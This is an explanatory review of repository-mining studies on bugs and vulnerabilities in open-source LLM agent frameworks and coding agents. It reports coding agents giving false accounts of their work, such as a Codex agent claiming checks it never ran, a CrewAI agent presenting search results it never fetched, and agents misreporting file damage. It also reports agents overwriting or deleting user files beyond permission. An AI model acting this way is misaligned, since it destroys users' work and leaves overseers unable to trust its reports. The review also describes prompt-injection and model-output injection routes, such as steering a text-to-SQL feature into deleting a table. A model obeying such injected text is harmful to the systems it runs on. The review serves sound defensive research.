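# Safety and security bugs in open-source LLM agent frameworks: what repository mining shows

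## What is being studied, and how are bugs mined from repositories?

An agent framework is a software library or runtime that connects a large language model to tools, memory and control logic so that it can carry out tasks. LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen are well-known open-source examples. Developers use a framework's ready-made components for searching the web, running code or sending email to build programs called agent applications. These applications often work with their users' files and accounts, so a fault in the framework can do more harm than a wrong answer.

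Most of these projects are hosted on GitHub, a site where developers keep code and discuss it in public. User complaints, code changes, releases and security notices accumulate there. Repository mining is the systematic collection and analysis of these records. Researchers have used it to learn which bugs occur in agent software, how often they occur, how quickly maintainers fix them and whether the fixes keep working.

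### How an agent acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise last week's changes to a software project. The framework sends the request to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot run anything itself, but the text it produces can include a proposal, in an agreed format, to use the tool that reads the change history on the project's folder. The framework interprets the proposal, matches it to a real tool and should check that the user's settings permit the call. The tool, which is ordinary software, then runs, and the framework adds its output to the model's context (the text the model works from). The model then either proposes another step or writes its answer.

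*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) divides the code behind this loop into five layers. The "intelligence" layer holds the prompts, the connections to models and the parsers that turn a model's reply into something a program can use. The "action" layer covers tools and code execution, "knowledge" covers memory and retrieval, and "orchestration" controls which agent does what and when the work stops. The "infrastructure" layer, beneath the others, runs the loop, carries messages and keeps logs.

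The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, covers the part of the agent loop that calls tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes its three roles: the host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant; the client is the connector inside it; and the server is the program that offers tools. At the start of a session, the client and server exchange lists of the features they support. The host can then request the server's tools, each of which comes with a name, a plain-language description and a formal specification of the arguments it accepts. The model reads the description when deciding whether to call the tool. According to Padilla, agents trust these descriptions and the content that servers supply, which makes several kinds of attack possible.

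Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are web services, while others run on the user's machine, under the user's identity and with the user's access to files. Developers can write either kind with a software development kit (SDK), which is a code library. The MCP project's documentation explains that SDKs can also be used to build clients. A flaw in an SDK can therefore affect many of the programs built with it.

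### Bugs, vulnerabilities and model mistakes

Zhang and colleagues study framework-level bugs, which they define as defects in a framework's own source code that occur however capable the model is. They exclude application-level bugs, where a developer misuses the framework or makes an error in their own logic. They also exclude task-level failures, where the code works as intended but the agent still fails, for example because the model invented a fact.

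Most framework bugs only inconvenience the user, for example by crashing the program on startup. A safety-relevant bug is a defect that can make an agent act outside what its user or operator allowed, expose data, or hide what the agent did, with or without an attacker. For example, if a framework ignores a setting that requires approval before each purchase, the safeguard is gone even though nobody attacked the system. A vulnerability is a safety-relevant bug that an attacker can exploit. Many vulnerabilities in these frameworks are taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as a command or a file access, without adequate checks.

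Prompt injection makes the sorting harder. It is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that the agent reads. A model that follows those instructions has made a mistake, but the framework's code may have no bug. If the model then requests a file outside the permitted folder, the tool may block the request. If it should have done so but didn't, there is a vulnerability for a developer to fix. Mining studies are much better at finding these vulnerabilities than at finding model mistakes alone, which seldom lead to a code change.

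### From records to counts

Zhang and colleagues chose five frameworks from a recent survey, aiming for a variety of designs: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They then searched each project's issues (the reports and requests that users file in public) for closed ones with a bug label. They kept only those with the status "completed", which removed reports that maintainers had closed without planning a fix.

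The researchers then linked bug reports to fixes. On GitHub, developers usually propose changes as pull requests, which maintainers review and then merge or reject. The researchers searched the first 100 events in each issue's history for references to pull requests. By their cutoff of 11 August 2025, they had 820 candidate issues, 419 of them from LangChain. To keep LangChain from dominating the sample, they randomly selected 100 of its issues, which left 501 to read by hand. They then removed duplicates, reports that described several bugs at once, and fixes that touched only test code or side tools, leaving a final set of 409 bugs.

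LangChain supplied about half of the candidates but only 88 of the 409 bugs in the deliberately balanced sample, so the pooled percentages do not represent the bugs a typical user meets. The sample also includes only bugs that have a fix, so it cannot show how many go unfixed.

Studies of security notices tend to search by keyword, which brings in false matches. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched public vulnerability records for "MCP" and the protocol's full name and got 119 hits. Removing duplicates and void entries left 108. Of these, 72 concerned a different MCP, since the abbreviation is also used in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare. Another 8 mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 were incomplete or unconfirmed, leaving 24, about a fifth of the original hits.

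A broader word list did better for Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They found 295 GitHub security notices from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 software packages, and then read each package's documentation to see whether it was related to language models. They found that 33 packages, with 35 notices, were unrelated, a false-match rate of about 12 per cent. But their list included the names of particular products, such as LangChain, Flowise and vLLM. The search would have missed flaws in less famous projects if the notices contained none of the keywords, and checking the matches afterwards could not recover them.

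People then label what is left. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one author read everything and drafted categories. Two authors then independently labelled the bugs in 11 batches, recording each bug's symptom, its cause in the code, the faulty component and the conditions that triggered it. They settled disagreements by discussion after each batch, with a third author as referee. The work took six person-months. Researchers start counting only after the labelling is finished. Others have used programs to scan tens of thousands of repositories, but at that scale nobody reads every case.

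### Do the labellers agree?

Two people who label the same bugs will agree on some of them by luck, particularly if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement in these studies, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their own overall frequencies. Multiplying the two labellers' frequencies for each label and adding up the products gives p_e. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

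If the labellers agree on whether 96 of 100 bugs are safety-relevant, kappa still depends on how often they say yes. If each says yes to half of the bugs, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92. If each says yes to only 5 bugs, p_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa drops to 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58, because most of the agreement is on bugs that are easy to label "no".

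Shifat and colleagues had two people sort 100 notices into ten categories of risk. They report a kappa of 0.76 and a value of 0.95 for Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when one label dominates. (In the example with 5 yeses, AC1 is about 0.96.) Rare categories probably explain the gap between the two values.

He et al. report only raw percentage agreement. Two reviewers checked 30 of the discarded records and agreed on 96.7 per cent, or 29 of 30, although the paper also states that both endorsed every exclusion. If one reviewer endorsed all 30 and the other 29, kappa would be zero. That would not prove the reviewers careless, because a sample in which nearly every record has the same right answer cannot show whether two people judge alike.

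Zhang and colleagues' average kappa, which measures agreement between labellers, was 0.68 in the first round, 0.96 in the second and above 0.89 from then on. It rose after the labellers discussed their differences and revised the categories, which is good evidence that they had learned to apply the same rules. Kappa doesn't measure whether those rules are the best ones for describing agent bugs.

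### What each kind of record leaves out

Issues are the most detailed source on how users experience a bug. They contain users' descriptions, error messages and sometimes arguments over whether the behaviour is a bug. The amount of detail varies. Of Zhang and colleagues' 409 bugs, 273 came with code to reproduce the problem or a usable description of the setup. Security flaws are often missing from issues because good practice is to report them privately.

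A commit, a saved change to the code, shows which lines a developer changed and when, but not always why. A maintainer can fix a security flaw under the message "tidy up path handling", and a researcher who searches commit messages for security terms will miss the fix.

A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability, its affected versions and its fix. On GitHub, its identifier begins with GHSA. Structured fields make advisories easy to count, but Shifat and colleagues found that no field records whether a language model is involved. An advisory can correctly label a flaw as code injection but have no field showing that text written by a model reaches the faulty code.

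CVE records come from MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. A record usually includes a CWE, a category from the standard list of weakness types, such as path traversal (access to files outside a permitted folder). It usually also has a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. It often lacks the date when someone first reported the flaw.

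### One record, step by step: CVE-2025-68145

Anthropic's mcp-server-git is an MCP server that lets an agent work with code repositories through Git, the standard program for tracking changes. Whoever starts the server can restrict it to one repository. According to MITRE's CVE record, *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the server did not check that the path in a later tool call was inside that repository.

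A search for "MCP" finds the record, and it remains after false matches are removed because its text is clearly about the right protocol. It is one of He and colleagues' 24 records. Duplicates can still inflate the count. The same flaw has a GitHub advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-J22H-9J4X-23W5* (2025), and on 7 July 2026 it also appeared in a database of Python vulnerabilities, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026). A program that counts identifiers would count this flaw as three vulnerabilities, and the third would appear to be new in the summer of 2026.

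The report is hard to link to its fix. Neither the CVE record nor the advisory links to the commit that repaired the flaw, and they give different fixed versions. The CVE record lists 2025.12.17, with advice to upgrade "upon release", while the advisory, amended on 20 December, lists 2025.12.18. Version 2025.12.17 seems never to have been released, since the *mcp-server-git* release list on piwheels, a catalogue of Python packages, goes from 2025.11.25 straight to 2025.12.18.

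Sources can also label the same bug differently. He et al. attribute CVE-2025-68145 to incomplete path handling, but according to the CVE record, the check was missing. They list its severity as Critical. GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored it 6.4 (Medium). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 (Critical), as CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records. The two scores use different versions of CVSS and rest on different judgements. GitHub's assessors counted harm only to systems beyond the server itself and assumed some user involvement, while the national database's assessors counted high impact on the server and assumed no user involvement.

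According to the official records, GitHub reserved the CVE number on 15 December 2025 and published the record two days later. The earlier dates come from *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, the security company that found the flaw. Cyata reported it privately on 24 June 2025. A day later the report had the status "informative", which on the reporting platform HackerOne means useful but not in need of action. Cyata sent a second report with further findings on 6 July, Anthropic reopened the first on 24 July, and acceptance followed on 10 September. Cyata dates the fix to 17 December.

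Others had noticed the problem before Cyata. Users could already read about the server ignoring the repository restriction in a public issue, and a GitHub user, sparesparrow, had proposed a fix in the pull request *Resolve #604 Running mcp-server-git with uvx gives full disk access*. A maintainer labelled the pull request "enhancement" on 27 March 2025 and changed the label to "bug" only on 8 July. Discussion continued into late July without a merge. A study that searched in June for pull requests labelled "bug" would have missed this one.

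Time to fix is the interval from a stated starting point to the fix. For this flaw, the interval shown below ends at the release of 2025.12.18.

| Starting point | Date | Days to fixed release |
|---|---|---|
| First listed release of the server | 21 November 2024 | 392 |
| Public proposal for a repair | 27 March 2025 at the latest | at least 266 |
| Private report by Cyata | 24 June 2025 | 177 |
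| Anthropic reopens the report | 24 July 2025 | 147 |
| Acceptance of the report | 10 September 2025 | 99 |
| Publication of the CVE record | 17 December 2025 | 1 |

The figure in the first row is based on the assumption that the flaw was there from the start. OSV lists every earlier version as affected, but lists the version that introduced the flaw as unknown. If we count to Cyata's date for the fix instead of the release date, each figure falls by one day and the last becomes zero.

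All of these numbers are correct, but they serve different purposes. The first row measures how long users were exposed, and the third is the one to use for judging how Anthropic handled a private report. The last row mostly measures how well the maintainers coordinated the announcement with the release, but its starting date, publication, is the only one that every CVE record includes. "Public disclosure" is also ambiguous here, since the complaint was public nearly nine months before the official notice.

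The time to fix can be negative when it is measured from publication. Cyata reported a related flaw in the same server, CVE-2025-68143, whose number also dates from 17 December. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists the fixed version as 2025.9.25, which was released 83 days earlier, on 25 September. Researchers have to decide whether to keep such values, set them to zero or drop them, and their choice affects the average.

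Data cleaning can introduce further errors. When a record gave only a year, He and colleagues stored the date as 1 January and flagged the missing precision separately. They warn against reading much into their monthly figures, which place 14 of the 24 vulnerabilities in January 2025 and only two in December. Three of the 24, all from mcp-server-git, have CVE numbers that date from 17 December, so at least one must be in the wrong month. The same caution should apply to any time to fix calculated from the dataset.

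GitLab's list also contains a later advisory for another missing path check in mcp-server-git. The fix came in version 2026.1.14, released 27 days after the December version. An incomplete fix is a change presented as a repair that leaves the flaw exploitable through another input or code path. A regression is the return of a fault that had been fixed, or a new fault introduced by a change. The labeller has to decide whether the January advisory describes a separate flaw, which would count as another vulnerability in the server, or the unfinished part of December's repair, which would count as a failed fix.

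## What do ordinary bugs in agent frameworks look like, and which bear on safety?

Most bugs in agent frameworks are ordinary programming mistakes, and users usually notice them because the program crashes. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied 409 fixed bugs: 146 from AutoGen, 88 from LangChain, 81 from SmolAgents, 77 from CrewAI and 17 from LangGraph. The table sorts them by symptom, meaning what the user saw.

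| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | 222 | 54% |
| Failure to start | 47 | 11% |
| Unexpected output | 41 | 10% |
| Unexpected internal state | 29 | 7% |
| Wrong execution order | 20 | 5% |
| User setting ignored | 14 | 3% |
| Incomplete or incorrect log | 12 | 3% |
| Slow or frozen | 9 | 2% |
| Other | 15 | 4% |

General programming faults caused 212 of the bugs, or 52 per cent. The largest group, with 51 bugs, is code that does not handle some case that comes up in practice. For instance, AutoGen's code runner did not support PowerShell, a Windows command language, so it gave PowerShell scripts the wrong file extension and then rejected them. A developer could fix most of these bugs without knowing anything about language models.

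Another 88 bugs (22 per cent) are agent-specific, meaning that a developer has to know how agents work to fix them. In 48 of these, the framework and the model were incompatible. The framework might send a request that the model's service rejected, or fail to read a reply in an unusual format. In 24 more, the framework mishandled the information given to the model. For example, a SmolAgents manager agent could not delegate because its built-in prompt specified an argument called "request" when the code required "task". The other 16 were coordination faults, such as ending a workflow too early.

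The rest of the sample, about 15 per cent, consists of 51 documentation errors, 47 problems with dependencies or the user's environment, and 11 cases of misuse by users. The framework's code was not at fault in these cases.

Among the 273 bugs with enough detail to identify a trigger, a specific configuration helped trigger 251, and a specific input helped trigger only 56. One recurring pattern was a specific pairing of a model with the client code that calls it. Frameworks support many models and services, so maintainers can't test every combination before a release.

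### Which fixes come with tests?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether each fix came with a test. Such a test can run automatically whenever someone changes the code, and it should fail if the old fault comes back.

| Layer | Bugs | Fixes with a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (model integration) | 101 | 47 | 47% |
| Orchestration | 82 | 54 | 66% |
| Action | 62 | 38 | 61% |
| Knowledge | 56 | 25 | 45% |
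| Infrastructure | 54 | 17 | 31% |
| Documentation | 54 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 409 | 181 | 44% |

Documentation fixes lower the average because a corrected tutorial hardly needs a test. Without those fixes, the share is 181 of 355, or 51 per cent.

The researchers highlight the intelligence layer, which has the most bugs and a test rate of only 47 per cent. They suspect that developers lack good tools for simulating an external model service in tests. But the rate is much lower for the infrastructure layer, which runs the agent's loop and keeps its logs. Part of the gap may be unavoidable because 21 of the 54 infrastructure bugs came from dependencies or the environment, which are hard to recreate in a test.

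### Have the bugs changed?

Zhang and colleagues compare their results with an earlier 2025 study by Xue, Zhao and colleagues, *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*. The earlier team started from 1,577 merged pull requests and identified 1,026 bugs: 521 in LangChain, 436 in LlamaIndex and 69 in Haystack. LlamaIndex and Haystack focus strongly on searching documents.

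Only 32 per cent of those bugs were crashes. Another 31 per cent were "incorrect functionality", where the program keeps running but does the wrong thing, and 16 per cent were unexpected output. The main causes were faulty code logic (38 per cent) and incorrect use of programming interfaces (25 per cent).

The newer study probably has a higher share of crashes because the two studies used different records. Users file an issue when something visibly breaks, whereas a pull request may also repair a fault that a developer spotted while reading the code. Xue and colleagues could not identify any symptom for 84 of their bugs, often because the pull request had no related issue. The choice of frameworks doesn't explain the difference. Crashes were 36 per cent of the LangChain bugs in the earlier study, and 54 of the 105 LangChain and LangGraph bugs, or 51 per cent, in the newer one.

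Zhang and colleagues also conclude that bugs have shifted from data processing, which had about 40 per cent of the earlier bugs, to model integration and coordination. Some of that shift comes from a change in definitions. The earlier team counted embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching, as data processing, while the later team counts them as part of the intelligence layer. The later team also left out the two document-search frameworks. Coordination bugs have probably become more common as frameworks took on teams of agents, but we can't tell by how much from the two sets of percentages.

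Three of the newer study's symptom categories have no counterpart in the earlier study: ignored settings, wrong execution order and incomplete logs. The earlier study would presumably have classified most such bugs as incorrect functionality. These two studies don't show whether such bugs have become more common.

### Which categories can matter without an attacker?

These three categories also bear most directly on safety. This is an interpretation, because Zhang and colleagues had no category for security or safety and did not rate how much harm a bug could do.

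In one kind of ordinary bug, the framework ignores a user's setting. In the researchers' example, a LangChain user asked for four GPUs, but the framework silently did all the work on the CPU. That is slow but harmless. If the setting had been a spending limit or a list of permitted tools, the same kind of fault would have removed a safeguard without warning. One cause is that the framework accepts an option but never passes it to the code that should act on it. The researchers found 10 bugs with that cause and note that such bugs rarely produce an error message.

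Wrong execution order covers steps that run out of sequence, workflows that stop early or continue when they should have stopped, and missing tool calls. For example, an AutoGen workflow containing loops ended before any of its agents had started. That failure isn't dangerous because the agents did nothing, but it can be dangerous when an agent skips a backup or a human review and continues to the next step.

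Incomplete logs make it harder to find out what an agent did, though they don't cause harm themselves. One AutoGen log of model calls left out the list of available tools, so an investigator could not have told whether the model had a safer option. Half of the 12 logging bugs were in the infrastructure layer, where code fixes are least likely to come with a test.

Together the three categories contain 46 bugs, or 11 per cent of the sample. The true number of safety-relevant bugs could be higher or lower, because many of the 46 were surely as harmless as the graphics processor example, while some bugs in other categories look more worrying. In one, AutoGen sent several system messages (a developer's standing instructions) to a Gemini model that responded only to the last. If a developer had put the agent's limits in an earlier message, those limits would have had no effect.

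In another example, classed as a documentation error, a CrewAI user switched on planning and the framework called an OpenAI model without warning, although the user had chosen a different provider. The user noticed because of an authentication error. If an OpenAI key had already been set, the call would presumably have worked, and the plan's contents would have gone to a company the user hadn't chosen for the task.

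Faults like these can exist in several frameworks at once. The researchers looked for 35 bugs in the other frameworks, either in existing reports or by adapting the code that triggered each bug, and found matches for 16. They had chosen some of the 35 because the bugs involved features that frameworks share, so the rate for all bugs is probably lower. In one adapted case, a LangChain chat history lost the details of tool calls when saved. Maintainers acknowledged the bug but, instead of fixing it, recommended moving to a newer memory system.

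### Why are there so few security bugs in these samples?

When someone reports an exploitable flaw privately, the maintainers can also prepare the fix privately and publish an advisory without anyone opening a public issue. A study that starts from issues labeled "bug", as Zhang and colleagues' does, will miss such a flaw even if the fix is public.

The effect is probably also visible in a larger sample from a separate team. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 bugs from the public trackers of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They started with closed issues that had a bug label and removed duplicates and false reports by hand. Only 66 of the bugs (1.7 per cent) were security bugs.

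The number mostly reflects what people are willing to post in public, so it isn't evidence that these tools have few vulnerabilities. It also depends on the categories, because each bug received only one type. A permission setting that has no effect, for example, could reasonably count as a functional bug, and functional bugs made up 67 per cent of the total.

### Bugs that depend on the model's reply

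An agent's harness is the code that surrounds the model, runs its tool calls and manages its context. Some failures occur only when the model replies in a certain way and the harness handles the reply badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, call these agent-reactive bugs.

The researchers collected all 32,373 issues that users had opened by April 2026 for Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters reduced these to 18,161 bug reports, of which 11,288 described steps that reached a model call. The researchers read the 3,037 of these that had enough discussion to analyse and identified 255 agent-reactive bugs. Two of them developed the categories on a small sample, then divided the remaining issues between them and discussed the uncertain ones, so most labels were initially one person's judgement. Unlike the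 409 framework bugs, the agent-reactive bugs did not need a fix to be included.

Silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 bugs (42 per cent), ahead of crashes with 71 (28 per cent). In a silent error, the agent seems to work normally and gives a fluent answer, but the result is wrong and no warning appears. A Codex agent told one user it had carried out checks that included opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting network traffic, but it had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of such calls. A CrewAI agent produced what looked like web search results without running its search tool.

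In another Codex case, the harness shortened a long session to save space and left out the edits the agent had already made. The agent drew up a new plan as though it had just started.

Whether a failure is visible depends heavily on the harness. When a model supplied a tool with an unexpected argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. Of the 82 Codex bugs, 56 were silent, compared with 5 of the 47 LangChain bugs. The true gap may be smaller, because a LangChain issue needed both a linked pull request and at least three commenters other than its author to enter the sample, while a Codex issue needed only one of the two. A crash is often safer than a silent failure because the user knows that something went wrong.

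Silent failures are also less likely to lead to a code change. In 87 bugs, the model ignored instructions or made false statements about what had happened, and 72 of these bugs produced silent errors. Developers merged a fix to the harness for 12 of the 87 (14 per cent), compared with 50 of the other 168 bugs (30 per cent). A study restricted to fixed bugs, such as the one of 409 bugs, will therefore tend to under-represent silent failures.

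Part of the reason is disagreement over whether the harness or the model is at fault. Across all 255 bugs, developers merged a harness fix for 62, blamed the model for 39, discussed 116 without settling on a remedy, and did not respond to 38. For example, a Codex user complained that the agent had overwritten their changes to a file without permission, and suggested that the harness check whether a file had changed before applying the model's edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the solution had to come from the model.

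For actions that are hard to undo, the user's request seems the more reasonable of the two positions, even if the first attempt at it failed. A check in code can apply however the model behaves, and a user can test whether it works. Still, better training could make the model less likely to overwrite files, and a check that blocks legitimate edits would be a nuisance.

### Bugs in programs built on the frameworks

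Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied agent applications instead of the frameworks beneath them. They read 4,341 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums and kept 1,268, of which 951 came from Stack Overflow. The agents used seven frameworks or were the developers' own designs. The researchers excluded GitHub repositories run by the frameworks' makers.

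The results are similar to those for frameworks. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 23 per cent on Stack Overflow and 30 per cent on GitHub. Crashes were the most common effect, at 61 per cent on Stack Overflow and 47 per cent on GitHub. The researchers could not determine the effect of 27 per cent of the GitHub bugs. Among bugs whose effects they could determine, crashes made up about 65 per cent on both sites.

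Two of the rarer effects are relevant to safety. "Tool ignored", where the agent does not call a tool, accounts for 2.2 per cent of the Stack Overflow bugs and 0.9 per cent of those on GitHub. "Silent fail", where the agent fails at a task and leaves no record of the failure, accounts for 1.6 per cent on Stack Overflow and 5.6 per cent on GitHub. Stack Overflow is a poor place to look for silent failures because developers don't ask about problems they haven't noticed.

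Islam and colleagues also built an agent to do the labelling. On the Hugging Face posts, it matched 39 per cent of a person's labels when it read only the original post, and 59 per cent when it also read the replies containing the solution. They used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The lower score may also reflect how little a bug report reveals before someone has explained the cause.

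### Failed approvals, permissions and sandboxes

Researchers find many more cases that bear on safety when they search for harm directly, without relying on bug labels. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) started from 16,586 GitHub issues and confirmed 547 safety issues in coding agents, after excluding setup errors, feature requests that users had framed as safety concerns, and functional bugs with no effect on operation.

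*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study of permissions. It covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports involve 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Confirmed harm appears in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone in 83.

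Coding agents can protect against such accidents by applying rules to their built-in tools for reading and writing files, filtering the model's commands, and running those commands in a sandbox that restricts which files they can reach. Many also ask the user to approve an action first. The harness contributed to the problem in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168, and the user's review of requests in 105. The table lists the main problems with protections and approvals, and one report can appear in several rows.

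| Problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed permission rules did not suit the task | 130 |
| Agent ran with automatic approval | 80 |
| Rules for built-in file tools did not cover commands | 77 |
| Filter judged a command's wording, not its effect | 52 |
| Sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose inside | 41 |
| Approval request did not make the effect clear | 31 |

Many of these are not bugs in the usual sense. An agent that skips approval because its user switched approval off is working as designed. According to Zhong and colleagues, users do this because a session can otherwise involve hundreds of approval requests, many of them hard to understand. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. A maintainer could close a report of this incident without changing any code, and a study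 of fixed bugs would then not include it.

Written instructions were a weak substitute for these controls. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction from the user. In 28 the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context when condensing a long session, so a model better at following instructions would not have helped. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports, so most of the reported problems did not require an attacker.

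Among reports where the outcome was clear, 40 per cent involved at least some loss the user could not reverse. Where reports recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in 11 per cent.

These percentages can't show how often agents fail, because people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a correctly blocked command, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without incident. The labels also came partly from an AI agent. The researchers labelled 100 reports themselves, had the agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

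Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the file system. Their file system holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, whichever command it uses. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the original files were still intact because the user had not yet approved the changes.

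## What kinds of security vulnerabilities are reported in agent frameworks and applications?

Most published vulnerabilities in agent software are types that security engineers have known for decades, such as code injection and path traversal. In a large minority of cases, however, the attacker reaches the faulty code through the language model, and the usual fix may not work.

### 221 vulnerabilities in 50 projects

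The most detailed classification comes from Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025). They searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 projects with the most stars (bookmarks from users) and added projects from two curated lists. After removing projects that had fewer than 1,000 stars or weren't agents, they had 123 and studied the 50 most popular. Their figures cover both frameworks and applications, because what they call "agent apps" includes frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex.

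The researchers searched the CVE catalogue, the projects' GitHub advisories, and public issues containing words such as "security" for vulnerabilities. They included issues because maintainers sometimes fix a reported flaw without publishing an advisory. After removing duplicates, they had 221 vulnerabilities.

These 221 records had 58 different CWE labels, but some labels overlapped, some were missing and some were wrong. CVE-2024-23752, for example, is a code injection flaw that was labelled as missing authorisation. The researchers therefore reclassified all the records by hand into 14 types. They don't report how often two labellers agreed, so it is hard to tell how much another team's counts would differ.

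| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | An attacker's input runs as program code | 48 |
| Path traversal | A file path leads outside the permitted folder | 39 |
| Authentication or authorisation failure | The program does not properly check who users are or what they may do | 35 |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker makes the server contact an address of their choice | 20 |
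| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's script runs in another user's browser | 20 |
| Denial of service | An attacker crashes or overloads the program | 16 |
| SQL injection | An attacker's input changes a database command | 15 |
| Cross-site request forgery | Another website sends requests in a logged-in user's name | 8 |
| Command injection | An attacker's input runs as an operating system command | 7 |
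| Five rarer types | | 13 |

The top three types account for 122 of the vulnerabilities, or 55 per cent. Shen and colleagues link each to how agents work and how people build them. Many agents run code to complete their tasks, which gives attackers an opportunity for code injection. Agents also handle many files, web pages and databases, and developers can easily overlook a path check. For the third type, they observed that many developers put core features first and neglected access control.

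They consider two kinds of attacker. One is an ordinary user of an online service who sends it malicious requests. The other plants content in a web page or file that the agent will later read, without ever contacting the service. In both cases the attack usually harms the server that hosts the agent, whereas the file losses in the previous section mostly involved coding agents.

### From the model to the tool

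The most common root cause, with 52 cases, is that a program passes the model's output to a tool without adequate checks. The type of vulnerability then depends on the tool. Unchecked output leads to code injection if the tool runs code, and to server-side request forgery if it fetches web pages.

The researchers' main example is CVE-2024-23751, a flaw in a LlamaIndex feature that lets people question a database in ordinary language. LlamaIndex inserts the user's question into a prompt, along with a description of the database's tables. The model replies with a command in SQL, the standard database language, and LlamaIndex extracts and runs it. A question about sales should produce a command that only reads data, but a malicious user can tell the model to write one that deletes a table, and LlamaIndex would run that too.

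Another LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-11958, is a useful comparison. LlamaIndex pasted the user's search words directly into an SQL command that its developers had written. The standard fix is to send the search words to the database separately, as data, so that they can't become part of the command.

The standard repair does not help with the first flaw, because the feature is meant to turn a user's words into a command. Developers can still limit the damage, for instance by connecting the feature to a database account that can only read certain tables. LlamaIndex's maintainers leave application developers to decide which commands users should be able to run.

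### How many vulnerabilities are specific to agents?

Shen and colleagues call a vulnerability agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves the prompts, the model or the retrieval system, which finds documents and adds them to the model's context. They count 82 of these, or 37.1 per cent of the 221. The root causes that fit their definition add up to that number:

| Where the flaw is | Vulnerabilities | Agent-specific |
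|---|---|---|
| User interface | 95 | 0 |
| Tools | 68 | 52 |
| Display of results | 29 | 3 |
| Retrieval system | 12 | 12 |
| Parser for model replies | 7 | 7 |
| Prompt handling | 5 | 5 |
| Model settings and errors | 3 | 3 |
| Outside the program | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 221 | 82 |

The 52 flaws in the "tools" row are the cases of unchecked model output. In the three display flaws, the user's browser runs scripts that the model wrote. The 95 interface flaws are much like those in other web applications.

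This definition is broad enough to count the LlamaIndex search flaw as agent-specific because it is in the retrieval system, although the attacker doesn't need the model to do anything. The same is true of flaws in a LangChain component that collects documents by following a website's list of its pages. A malicious list could direct the component to private addresses inside a company's network or keep it running indefinitely.

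A stricter count, limited to flaws that depend on what the model writes, includes the 52 tool flaws, the 7 parser flaws, the 3 display flaws and 1 unhandled error, for a total of 63, or 29 per cent. This is probably the better measure of how often the model is part of the attack, though the broader figure is more useful for deciding which components to inspect.

### Familiar weaknesses in recurring combinations

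Shifat and colleagues studied 295 GitHub security advisories and found 99 different CWEs, but no new kind of weakness in the code. Code injection was the most common label, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Deserialisation turns stored data back into objects that a program can use, and some methods of doing this will run code hidden in the data.

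The researchers then randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories for packages with a definite or possible connection to language models. They classified these a second way, using a list of risks in language model applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. A CWE describes a mistake in the code, while the OWASP categories describe how a system built around a model becomes exposed. One advisory could receive several labels.

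| OWASP risk | Meaning | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model depart from its intended behaviour | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data leaks | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts resources or money | 17 |
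| Improper output handling | The program uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
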